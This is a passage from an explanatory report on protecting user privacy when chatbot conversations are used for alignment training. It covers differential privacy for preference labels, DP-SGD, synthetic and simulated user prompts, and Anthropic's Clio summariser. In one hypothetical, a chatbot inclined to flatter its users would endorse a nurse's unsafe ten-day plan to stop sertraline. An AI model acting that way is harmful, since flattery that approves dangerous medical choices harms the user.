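However, people usually have more than one conversation. If the nurse has ten in the dataset, each with an epsilon of 1, the combined limit is an epsilon of 10, which allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. A company can avoid this by counting everything from one user as a single record. Counting by conversation is especially misleading if a summary of the user's earlier chats appears above each prompt, as it can in Project Lily, because facts from one conversation then appear in the records of others.

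Even a guarantee for each user doesn't fully protect Neil. If his sister also asks the chatbot about his marriage, he appears in two users' data, and the guarantee limits what the model reveals from each user's data separately.

### Randomised response

The simplest way to protect a label is to reverse it at random. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the technique, called randomised response, in 1965. Before a label leaves the reviewer's computer, software keeps it with probability

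e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and otherwise reverses it. At an epsilon of 1, the software keeps about 73.1 per cent of labels. A company that receives "B is better than A" can't be sure that the reviewer chose B, and the reviewer can plausibly deny it.

The company can still learn what reviewers think as a group. Suppose 70 per cent of them would prefer Reply B, which advises the nurse not to rush. The share of labels that arrive in favour of B is

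0.70 × 0.731 + 0.30 × 0.269 = 0.592

or about 59 per cent. The engineers know how often the software reverses a label, so they can recover the true figure:

(0.592 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.70

The correction removes the bias but increases the sampling error, because it divides by 0.462. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the estimate rises from 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The company needs about 5.4 times as many labels to restore the original precision. The table gives the same calculation for other privacy budgets.

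| Epsilon | True labels kept | Share reported for B | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 477 times as many |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 54.9% | 20 times |
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.2% | 5.4 times |
| 2 | 88.1% | 65.2% | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 98.2% | 69.3% | 1.1 times |

### The price of hiding labels

A reward model has to predict people's choices from the text of the replies, which takes more than estimating one percentage. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, worked out how much accuracy the model loses under differential privacy. In their analysis, a reply's score is a weighted sum of d features of the text, and the engineers estimate the weights from n labels.

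If engineers treated the randomised labels as genuine, they would underestimate how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to cancel the effect of the reversals. Without privacy, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Randomised response adds an error of the order of

1/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n)

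They also proved that no other method of this kind can do much better, as long as the scores stay within a moderate range.

This is the local model of privacy, in which the company never receives the true labels. In the central model, the company collects the true labels and adds noise once, during training. The added error is then at least of the order of

√d / (n(ε + δ))

The two formulas measure error in slightly different ways, so only their dependence on n and epsilon is comparable. With a hundred times as many labels, the error added by privacy falls by a factor of ten in the local model and a hundred in the central one. Chowdhury and colleagues also designed a central method whose error falls at the faster rate, though it may depend more heavily on the number of features than the formula requires.

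Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, reached an even more favourable result for the central model. They studied how quickly an algorithm learns to pick the best reply as the dataset grows, and found that hiding the labels did not slow the rate of improvement for very large datasets. A company with millions of labels could therefore protect them with little loss in learning speed, if the labellers trust it with their true answers.

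Local privacy is harder to afford. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, show that randomised response reduces the effective number of labels by a factor of

((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))²

They tested the effect on a small Llama model with 38,821 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic released to train helpful and harmless assistants. By their formula, those comparisons are as informative as about 97 comparisons without privacy noise at an epsilon of 0.1, about 2,300 at 0.5 and about 22,500 at 2.

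The win rate after training with private labels rose as the privacy guarantee weakened, from 53.0 per cent at an epsilon of 0.1 to 55.4 per cent at 0.5 and 60.7 per cent at 2. The model's win rate before preference training was 53.8 per cent. With 2,313 test examples, the results at 0.1 and 0.5 could differ from that starting point by chance. A model trained on the true labels reached 70.4 per cent, but Wu and colleagues trained it by a different method, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

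#### Hiding labels in direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on preference labels. Jiang and colleagues designed a private version called PrivDPO. They noticed that reversing a label reverses the resulting change to the model but keeps it on the same line, which depends only on the text. Adding noise along that line is enough to hide the label.

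Suppose ordinary DPO would push the model towards Reply B with a strength of 0.4 if the reviewer preferred B, and towards Reply A with a strength of 0.6 if the reviewer preferred A. When the reviewer prefers B, PrivDPO at an epsilon of 1 pushes towards B with a strength of 0.98 about 73 per cent of the time and towards A with a strength of 1.18 the rest of the time, which still averages 0.4 towards B. When the reviewer prefers A, the same two pushes occur with their probabilities swapped, so neither push reveals the choice with certainty.

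PrivDPO is mathematically equivalent to reversing labels at random and applying a correction like the one in Chowdhury and colleagues' loss. Its advantage over plain randomised response comes from that correction, so it still needs more labels. Engineers can add it to existing training software with few changes. Jiang and colleagues used it on models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The guarantee assumes a single pass through the data, and each further pass uses the same amount of privacy budget again.

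### People who give many labels

Contractors who rate replies all day reveal more about their views through the whole series of choices than through any one choice. Protecting the whole series requires a privacy guarantee for each person rather than for each rating. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that this stronger guarantee reduces accuracy much more.

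With randomised response, a person who gives m labels has to divide the privacy budget ε among them, so each label gets ε/m. Suppose 1,800 people give 50 labels each, with a budget of 3 per person. Each label gets 0.06, and the software keeps the label unchanged only 51.5 per cent of the time. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the 90,000 labels are worth about 81 ordinary ones. If the same people had given one label each, the 1,800 labels would have been worth about 1,475, so asking each person for more labels makes the estimate worse.

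Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting the company see the true labels. Their method averages the changes that each person's labels would make to the model, leaves out people whose averages are far from everyone else's, and adds noise to the combined result. An average of 50 labels varies less from person to person than a single label does, so the method needs less noise to hide any one person. In theory, its error falls as people give more labels.

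The researchers trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 labels from each of 1,800 people. GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the model before preference training. Under a strict privacy budget, with an epsilon of 3, the trained model won only 39 per cent of the comparisons, so the training had made it worse. At an epsilon of 8, it won 63 per cent, but that budget allows an attacker's odds to change by a factor of nearly 3,000.

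Excluding people whose ratings differ from everyone else's also has a drawback that may not show up in a win rate. Such a person may be careless, but may also know something the other raters don't, perhaps because they are the only nurse in the group.

### DP-SGD

None of these methods protects the nurse's message, because they treat the text as public. To protect a whole record, engineers generally use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

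In ordinary training, software takes a small batch of records and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every parameter so that the model fits the batch better. It then adjusts the model slightly and moves on to another batch. The batch's gradient is the average of the gradients for the individual records, but the software doesn't have to calculate those separately. A record that the model fits poorly can have a very large gradient and thus a strong influence on the result.

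DP-SGD limits this influence in two steps. It first works out each record's own gradient g and clips it to a maximum length C:

clip(g) = g × min(1, C / length of g)

If C is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. The software then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (average clipped gradient + noise)

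No record can move the average by more than a known amount, so engineers can calculate how much noise will hide any one record's effect. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and accounting software tracks the total.

DP-SGD protects details that a redaction filter would miss. It limits the influence of everything in the conversation, so the software doesn't need to detect that Dunmore Feed could identify someone. But for the same reason, the model can't learn much from a case that appears only once. If the nurse's conversation is the only one about stopping a medicine before a custody hearing, the model will learn almost nothing specific from it.

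Noise also does more damage when training adjusts more parameters, because each parameter's update gets its own noise. Jiang and colleagues point out that one record's gradient takes more than 100 gigabytes of memory in a model with over 30 billion parameters. Standard systems for training such models split gradients across many chips and have no built-in way to clip each record's gradient separately.

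### Adding noise only to the reward model

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue that a company should use DP-SGD to train the reward model but not the chatbot. Their guarantee covers the message, both replies and the label. They rely on a property of DP called post-processing: a calculation on a private result stays private as long as it doesn't use the original data again. The company can therefore use the private reward model's scores freely.

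Reward models also suit DP-SGD better. When a chatbot assigns a reply a very low probability, training on that reply can produce a very large gradient, which clipping then distorts. Cho and Sun keep a language model fixed and train only a small scoring layer on top of it. That layer's gradients have a known maximum length, so engineers can set the clipping threshold C high enough that clipping rarely changes them.

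The main experiment used 40,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, 32,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. All methods started from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. The table shows how often each trained model gave the higher score to the reply that people had preferred, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Method | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.93% | 59.44% | 59.69% |
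| Private reward model and private chatbot training | 53.02% | 52.85% | 52.82% |
| Private DPO | 51.86% | 51.92% | 51.99% |

The private reward model did best at every privacy budget, but the comparison is uneven. It scores a reply by the reward it assigns, while the other methods use the probability that the chatbot would write that reply. It also had only 2,049 parameters to train, while the chatbots in the other methods had 102,400. Since the table includes no model trained without DP, it can't show how much DP reduced accuracy.

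Privacy may have reduced the reward model's accuracy very little, since quadrupling the privacy budget raised it by less than one percentage point. In Cho and Sun's theory, the loss in quality has an ordinary part proportional to d/n and a privacy part proportional to d/(n²ε²). With 32,000 records and an epsilon of 0.5, the privacy part is thousands of times smaller, if one ignores constants. Cho and Sun suggest that the fixed language model limits accuracy, because the scoring layer can use only the features the language model provides. An accuracy of 59 per cent is still low for a reward model used to train a chatbot.

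Cho and Sun use the reward model without training the chatbot. The chatbot writes several replies, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In one example, a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. The highest-scoring reply gave an invented number when the chatbot wrote two or four replies, and was a refusal when it wrote eight or more. The method can select a good reply only if the chatbot writes one.

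The guarantee also depends on how the company trains the chatbot afterwards. If engineers reused the nurse's message as a prompt during RLHF, the reward model's guarantee would no longer cover the chatbot, because they would be using the original data again. They would have to use public prompts or apply differential privacy again during RLHF. The same is true if a reviewer rewrites a reply to the nurse and the engineers use it for supervised fine-tuning.

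### Transferring preferences to public prompts

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, present DPPrefSyn, a method that sorts private comparisons into groups reflecting similar tastes and trains a private reward model for each group. A language model then writes five replies to each public prompt. One of the reward models, chosen at random, weighted by group size, picks the best and worst replies, which become a new comparison for training.

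On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o preferred the replies of a chatbot trained with DPPrefSyn to the dataset's own preferred replies 56.5 per cent of the time at an epsilon of 2. The figure was 37.0 per cent when the chatbot was trained directly on the private data with DP-SGD, and 38.7 per cent when it was trained on that data without any privacy protection. Gao and Yang attribute much of DPPrefSyn's gain over non-private training to the language model, which wrote better replies than those in the original dataset.

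DPPrefSyn's performance depends heavily on which language model writes the replies. In a test on another public dataset at an epsilon of 4, it scored 60.3 per cent with replies from a Qwen model and 42.3 per cent with replies from a Llama model, while DP-SGD on the real data scored 45.8 per cent. Gao and Yang report that DPPrefSyn kept its advantage in other tests where every method used the same prompts or the same source of replies.

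They also tested whether an attacker could tell which records a company had used for training. For a Qwen model trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 4, the attack ranked a real training record above an unused one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent without DP and 50 per cent for guessing. This is consistent with the guarantee, since an epsilon of 4 lets an attacker's odds change by a factor of up to 55, but it shows that a model can satisfy DP and still reveal a good deal about who was in its training data. The same attack did hardly better than guessing against models trained on DPPrefSyn's comparisons.

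### Users, raters and the people they mention

Much of the research on differential privacy for preference data protects the person who chose between a model's replies, often a contractor, but not the user who wrote the message.

| Method | Who gains privacy | What the company still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | The person who chose a reply | The conversation and a label that may be false |
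| Central label privacy | The person who chose a reply | The conversation and the true label |
| User-level label privacy in Zhang and colleagues' method | A person who gave many labels | The conversations and all the true labels |
| DP-SGD on whole records | The user, people the user mentions, and the person who chose a reply | Everything |

Treating the text as public is reasonable for some datasets, such as the one in the summarisation experiment, where the Reddit posts were already online and a model wrote the summaries. It is clearly wrong for the nurse's message. The label on her message reveals only that a reviewer thought she shouldn't stop sertraline in ten days, which most clinicians would also think. Jiang and colleagues say that hiding the label is insufficient when the prompt itself is sensitive.

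Label privacy matters more when the rater's choice reveals something sensitive. A reviewer who compares answers about abortion or a strike may disclose political views that could lead to harassment or job loss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of investment advisers, whose ratings of financial advice could expose their own strategies. Sometimes the user is also the rater, as when a chatbot shows someone two replies and asks which is better. Label privacy would then hide which reply the user preferred but leave the user's message unprotected.

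A contractor who wants to hide opinions from an employer needs randomised response, because central methods give the employer the true labels. But employers have reason to check individual ratings, since one worker Cox interviewed admitted to giving worthless ones. At an epsilon of 1, randomised response would reverse more than a quarter of a careful contractor's labels, so the employer would need many more labels to tell careful work from guessing.

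Differential privacy on whole records is most valuable to users when a company trains the chatbot directly on conversations or publishes a model that anyone can download and examine. It matters less for a reward model that stays inside the company.

In every case, the reviewer reads the message before DP has any effect. DP might still reduce exposure indirectly by helping companies get more use out of conversations already reviewed. Gao and Yang's comparisons can train any number of later models without using more of the privacy budget, so a company that relied on them might need to show reviewers fewer new conversations.

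## Synthetic conversations in place of real ones

A company can also apply differential privacy before anyone reads a conversation. It trains a generator, a language model that writes messages in the style of the company's users, and gives reviewers those messages so that they don't have to read real ones. Noise added during training limits how much of what a user wrote the generator can memorise and reproduce.

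Yu, Kairouz and colleagues at Google Research proposed using synthetic conversations in place of real ones for alignment training in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had discussed the privacy risks of annotation before. To show that the risk was real, they examined 12,472 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The site's researchers had tried to remove every conversation containing personally identifiable information before publishing the collection, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still flagged more than 6,000 possibly sensitive pieces of text. When the team checked samples by hand, the share that was genuine ranged from 21 per cent for names to 41 per cent for job titles, which suggests that over 1,000 had slipped through.

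### From real prompts to synthetic ones

The method has two stages. In the first, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 180,000 real prompts with a variant of DP-SGD, then had it write a million synthetic prompts. Writing more prompts uses no more of the privacy budget, because the generator is already private.

The noise distorts the mix of subjects, so the generator may write too much about some things and too little about others. The second stage corrects this:

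1. Software turns each synthetic prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts the million prompts into 1,000 clusters.
2. It assigns each real prompt to the nearest cluster and counts how many each cluster receives.
3. It adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 10, to every count.
4. It draws synthetic prompts from each cluster in proportion to the noisy counts.

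Suppose 900 of the 180,000 real prompts fall in a cluster about Python code, and the noise changes the count to 908. If the company wants 180,000 synthetic prompts, it keeps 908 from that cluster, even if the generator wrote 10,000 that belong there.

This correction raised epsilon only slightly, from 5.94 to 5.98, because one real prompt can change only one count, and by no more than one. It also raised the synthetic prompts' similarity to the real ones from 0.912 to 0.975, on a measure where 1 is the maximum. FLAN, a public collection of prompts based on standard language tasks, scored 0.124 on the same measure.

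The nurse's message would influence the generator slightly and add one to the count of a cluster, perhaps one about antidepressants. A reviewer might then see a synthetic prompt like this from the same cluster:

> I've been taking sertraline for about a year and feel much better. Can I just stop or do I have to do it slowly?

The reviewer can still reward a reply that advises against stopping suddenly. The synthetic conversation leaves out Neil, Dunmore Feed and the custody hearing, but it also leaves out the pressure that made the nurse want to hurry.

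### How well the synthetic prompts worked

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 7 billion parameters on different sets of prompts and answers. Each model then replied to 800 real prompts, and GPT-4 compared its replies with those of a model trained on FLAN.

| Training data | Epsilon | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public FLAN prompts | No private data | 50% |
| Real prompts | No DP | 68.9% |
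| Synthetic prompts, resampled | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic prompts, resampled | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic prompts, not resampled | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real prompts and answers, trained with DP | 5.94 | 60.7% |

The FLAN figure is 50 per cent because that model is the baseline and is compared with itself. At an epsilon of 5.98, synthetic prompts produced about 94 per cent of the improvement that real prompts did. The model trained on synthetic prompts won 48 per cent of direct comparisons with the model trained on real ones. With 800 test prompts, a gap that small could be due to chance.

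In the last row, engineers keep the real prompts and apply DP when they train the chatbot. An answer to a real prompt can repeat private details, as Reply B does when it mentions the nurse's day in court, so the training has to protect the answers too. Answers are usually much longer than prompts, and Yu and colleagues suspect that protecting them reduces the model's quality more. With synthetic prompts, the noise affects only the generator. The prompts are already private when someone answers them, so engineers can train the chatbot in the ordinary way. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the results. Training with DP on real prompts and answers also means that reviewers still read real messages.

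The team repeated the comparison with RLHF on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model. Rewards and win rates followed nearly the same course with synthetic prompts as with real ones, while FLAN prompts gave worse results.

### What the experiment left out

No human reviewer took part in this training. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, at about $80 per 100,000, and an existing reward model, trained on public preference data, supplied the rewards. The results therefore show that synthetic prompts can replace real ones when machines do the annotation. They do not show whether people's ratings of replies to synthetic prompts would train a chatbot as well as their ratings of replies to real ones. Gao and Yang's synthetic comparisons do not show this either, because their method starts from choices that people made between real replies.

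The choice of data also made the test easier. Yu and colleagues used only the first message of each English conversation and discarded the chatbot's replies. They also dropped every conversation that a moderation filter had flagged or in which the collection's curators had masked a person's name. This filtering reduced the data from about 780,000 prompts to 500,000 and would have removed the nurse's message, which names her husband, so the experiment is least informative about the conversations that most need protection. Single prompts also cannot reveal faults that develop over several turns, such as a chatbot giving good advice and then abandoning it when the user objects.

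The guarantee covers one prompt, not one user, so ten prompts from the nurse could bring the combined epsilon to about 60.

A leak test illustrates the effect of repetition. The researchers planted invented phone numbers and addresses in the training prompts, some once and others 10 or 100 times. A generator trained without DP reproduced both of the secrets planted 10 times when given the words that preceded them. The DP generators reproduced none, even after 100 repetitions, but repetition still had some effect. When the researchers ranked the planted secrets among 10,000 alternatives by how well the model had learned them, the better of the two secrets planted 100 times ranked 698th at an epsilon of 5.94. By chance, the better of two would rank about 3,300th on average. Secrets planted once ranked no better than chance.

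*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by Google researchers, recommends protecting all of one user's data as a single unit wherever possible. It adds that even this may fail to protect a secret that many users share, such as when employees of one company all paste the same confidential document into a chatbot.

### Methods without private fine-tuning

Private fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power, and the company needs access to the generator's parameters. Ponomareva and colleagues compare it with two alternatives that use a language model without fine-tuning it.

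In the first, DP inference, software gives many copies of a model different private examples and asks each to write a similar text. Each copy assigns probabilities to the next token. The software combines these probabilities, adds randomness, picks one token and gives it to every copy, so no single example has much influence on the result. Every token uses some of the privacy budget, which limits how much text the method can produce. By the survey's estimate, 1,000 private examples yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each at an epsilon of 10. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method of this kind and acknowledges that its quality will be lower than that of private fine-tuning.

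The second alternative is private evolution. A model writes a set of candidate texts without seeing any private data. Software then counts each private text as a vote for the candidate closest to it in meaning and adds noise to the totals. The model writes variations on the candidates with the highest totals, and the process repeats. This can work with fewer than 1,000 private texts and with strict privacy budgets. But someone has to write instructions for the first candidates, which is hard to do well for data that nobody may read. The private texts are also used only to select among texts the model has already written. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) makes the related criticism that, in voting methods, later variations add no information from the private data beyond the original selection.

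That paper's own method fine-tunes a much smaller generator, with 140 million parameters according to the survey, and guides it with a noisy count of the topics in the private data. Ponomareva and colleagues report that its output is as good as, or slightly better than, that of a privately fine-tuned model ten times the size. *DP-RFT* (2026) combines voting with training. Its generator writes texts, receives a higher reward for those that get more noisy votes from the private data, and learns to write more like them. This narrowed the gap between private evolution and private fine-tuning, but the tests used news articles, meeting transcripts and medical abstracts, not chats.

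Ponomareva and colleagues still recommend private fine-tuning for companies with enough data and computing power. A company with millions of conversations has little reason to choose a weaker method, unless it wants to avoid collecting the text at all. Length remains a problem. Most research has produced texts of up to a few hundred tokens, and private generators tend to write shorter texts than people do. Yu and colleagues found that one cause is that long prompts tend to produce large gradients, so a low clipping threshold reduces their influence more and biases the generator towards short ones. A chatbot conversation can run to many pages, and nobody in these studies has generated whole conversations of that length under DP.

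### Apple's synthetic messages

In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple describes a working system that uses a form of private evolution to improve features such as email summaries without collecting anyone's email. A language model first writes messages on many subjects, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30. Apple sends embeddings of these messages to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and returns a noisy signal about which synthetic message is closest. Apple learns which messages are closest most often across all devices, but not which one any particular device selected. It can then write variations, such as replacing tennis with football, and run another round.

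Apple's method protects users more than Yu and colleagues' method does, because the real text never reaches the company. Someone whose email mentions a custody hearing does not have to trust Apple's engineers or contractors with it. But a company that answers chatbot messages on its own servers already has the text, so the main benefit would be keeping reviewers from seeing it. Apple's purpose is also narrower, since it wants test and training messages that resemble common emails and does not need to find out which strange request made a chatbot give dangerous advice.

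Apple uses a similar technique to learn which prompts people give to Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji. It sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it, which keeps unique prompts out of the results.

### Synthetic text without a formal guarantee

Developers can also generate text without DP, which takes less compute and preserves more detail. They might fine-tune a generator on real conversations, or show a model one conversation and ask for a similar one. A model shown the nurse's message might change her into a school secretary but keep the custody hearing, the sertraline and the town of 3,000. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception."

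*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such text reveals about the records its generator learned from. The tests used clinical records, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and European legal documents. In each test, an attacker had a real record and a synthetic dataset, and had to decide whether the generator had learned from that record. The researchers focused on atypical records because an average over all records can hide a serious risk to a few.

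With an ordinarily fine-tuned generator, the best attacks identified 34 to 61 per cent of the atypical records on three of the four datasets, while wrongly flagging at most 5 per cent of the records the generator had not seen. On the posts about side effects, the dataset most like the nurse's message, they identified 53 per cent. Attackers with only the record and the synthetic text did almost as well as those with extra information. Generators that only prompted or steered a model, instead of fine-tuning it on the records, leaked far less, even without DP.

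This kind of attack requires the text of the record. Someone who found the nurse's message on a shared computer could check whether a company had used it, but would learn nothing new about her medicine. The danger is that if a synthetic dataset reveals that a record was present, the dataset may also contain recognisable pieces of that record. The researchers chose the best of 32 measures after seeing the results, so a real attacker would do somewhat worse. But an attack whose measures were chosen in advance was nearly as accurate against the fine-tuned generators, so selecting the measures afterwards explains little of the leakage.

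### Simulated users

Developers can avoid using real conversations by having a language model play the user. They describe a person and a goal, and the model writes that person's side of the conversation. This exposes no user's chats to reviewers, unless the developers took the description from a real chat. It also produces long conversations easily, which private generators do not. But simulated users behave differently from real ones.

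*AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated and real users of a conversational search system. The simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier comparing a simulated message with a real one rated the simulated one as more artificial 88 per cent of the time. Telling the model to be terse, repeatedly revising its instructions and showing it real messages changed simple statistics such as length, but a classifier could still easily distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

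Customer service shows the same pattern. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 15.3 per cent of people's turns were short, compared with 1.0 per cent of those written by GPT-4o. Simulated customers often gave a full name, email address, order number and date, when a real one would just ask for help with a return "under Sarah". They were also more polite and less likely to accuse anyone. The paper concludes that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for the systems they test.

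A simulated version of the nurse might write this:

> Hello! I have been taking 50 mg of sertraline daily for two years and would like to stop before an important event on 14 May. Could you please explain how to taper safely and what side effects to expect?

The real nurse doesn't mention her dose, asks how fast she can stop, and assumes a court will hold her treatment against her. A chatbot inclined to flatter its users might congratulate her and write the ten-day plan. The same chatbot could easily give the simulated nurse a good answer because she asked for a safe one, and reviewers reading that conversation would see no fault to correct.

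*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators and found a large gap between simulated and real user behaviour in both coding and writing. The simulators left out some common habits of real users and added others that real users don't have. Pairing simulators with different weaknesses was a first step towards closing the gap.

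Hiring people to play users has a similar drawback. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of contractors who talk to a voice assistant for a research dataset. The contractors' speech is likely to be more uniform, articulate and self-censored than the commands of real users.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Private generators lose unusual messages for a different reason, which follows from the definition of DP. Suppose that, without the nurse's message, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the synthetic dataset includes a school nurse who wants to stop sertraline before a custody hearing. Adding her message can raise that chance to at most

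e^ε × 0.000001 + δ

With Yu and colleagues' delta of 0.0000005, this limit is about one in 53,000 at an epsilon of 2.91 and one in 2,500 at 5.98. A better algorithm could not raise these limits, because a dataset that reliably included her case would reveal that she had written to the chatbot.

The limit is much looser for a case that many people share. If 100 users write about stopping a medicine before a court date, the definition allows the generator to learn the pattern while hiding each user. Whether the generator actually learns it depends on how the number of examples compares with the noise.

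In Yu and colleagues' second stage, an average cluster receives 180 real prompts. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 will usually leave that count between 160 and 200, so the cluster keeps roughly its proper share. A cluster with three real prompts will get a count of zero or less about 38 per cent of the time, and the synthetic dataset will then include nothing from it. A cluster with no real prompts will get a positive count about half the time. For clusters this small, the method hardly distinguishes a real user's unusual concern from one that the generator made up.

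The resampling also cannot restore what the first stage lost. The nurse's message counts towards the nearest cluster, even if the match is poor. If the generator never wrote about court dates, her message produces one more ordinary question about antidepressants. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) similarly criticises earlier methods for capturing only the average properties of a dataset.

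Some systems deliberately exclude rare texts. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary DP is not enough, because it allows a synthetic text to resemble one person's unusual message as long as that message's presence in the data did not make the resemblance much more likely. The method groups users' texts by meaning and discards any group that is too small. It then averages the embeddings in each remaining group, adds noise, and turns the result back into text. The paper counts a text as rare if fewer than 100 others, out of about a million, are close to it in meaning.

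The researchers tested the method on chats from LMSYS, the collection Yu and colleagues used. At an epsilon of 4, 74 per cent of the common texts had a synthetic text close to them, compared with 84 per cent without the noise. These figures exclude rare texts, so a high score does not mean the synthetic texts cover everything users write about. Reviewers at a company that used such a method would not see subjects that only a few users raise.

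Among the common texts, those with fewer neighbours also had less accurate synthetic counterparts. The method adds the same amount of noise to each group's total and then divides by the group's size, so a group of 1,000 has a tenth as much noise as a group of 100.

People who write unusual messages may also get less protection from differential privacy (DP). Sun and colleagues found that DP sharply reduced leakage, but less for atypical records than for random ones. A tenth of the records accounted for about 40 per cent of the remaining leakage, and the researchers could not predict from a record's content whether it would be one of them. This evidence is weaker than their results without DP. When generators were fine-tuned with DP, the best attacks ranked a record used in training above an unused one about 59 per cent of the time on average, and picking the best of 32 measures from about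 100 releases could produce a figure close to that by chance.

### What the lost cases mean for safety

Many people ask how to stop taking sertraline, and a chatbot trained on many versions of the question will probably answer the ordinary ones well. The nurse's version is rare and dangerous because she has a deadline, a reason to hide her treatment and a mistaken idea of what a judge will think. Training the chatbot on common versions may help it answer hers, but a company could not confirm this from synthetic prompts that never include such a case.

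A large service also receives many rare cases. Suppose one message in 100,000 combines a medical question with pressure of this kind. A dataset of 180,000 prompts would contain about two such messages, and the noise would hide them. A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day would receive 10,000 such messages in that time.

By the same arithmetic, a larger dataset would partly solve this problem. The noise needed to hide one prompt in a count stays the same as the dataset grows, so a company with 180 million prompts would have about 1,800 such cases and could keep them as a group. It could also use software to select the conversations about stopping a medicine and train a separate generator on them, which would make the nurse's situation less unusual within the set. Researchers using public collections cannot do this on the same scale, so their results may overstate how much a large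 company would lose. Neither approach would preserve a case that only a handful of people have raised.

Clinicians and lawyers could write some of the missing cases by hand. A doctor who knows that patients sometimes stop antidepressants before a court hearing or a job interview can invent a realistic example without reading anyone's chat. This works for dangers that experts already recognise. To find other dangers, a company would still need some real conversations, preferably from people who had agreed beforehand to let reviewers read them, as WildChat's users did when they agreed to share theirs.

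## Having AI systems read the conversations instead of people

A company can also have an AI system read the real conversations and give staff only a summary or a score. The system can go through a million chats, including the unusual ones that a private generator would lose. Companies use such systems to learn what people do with a chatbot and to judge its replies in place of human reviewers.

### How Clio summarises conversations

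Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to sort conversations with Claude by subject. Analysts see descriptions of the groups but not the conversations. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A small Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done. Ordinary software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
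2. Software turns the answers into embeddings and sorts them into clusters of similar conversations.
3. A larger Claude model looks at a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Claude arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map or a tree, and can colour the clusters by language, length or other features.

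Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

The first step might reduce the nurse's message to "the user wants advice on stopping an antidepressant before a deadline". This summary would then join a cluster with a title such as "Give advice on changing or stopping psychiatric medicines". An analyst would see the cluster's title and size, but nothing about Neil or Dunmore Feed.

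Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information. Software then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes the remaining clusters has the same instructions as the first. A final model, the auditor, removes any descriptions that still contain private information. Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to include details that point to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

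Tamkin and colleagues tested the sorting on 19,476 synthetic chats that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84 per cent. The researchers gave Clio the list of topics for this test, so the figures don't show whether it would find the right topics unaided. Synthetic chats are also probably easier to sort than real ones.

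The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations, and an AI auditor scored text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies no one). About 10 per cent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 per cent after the first summary. No cluster description scored below 4. The auditor had been right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers made the private examples by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions. Its accuracy on those examples is weaker evidence that it can detect details that identify someone only in combination.

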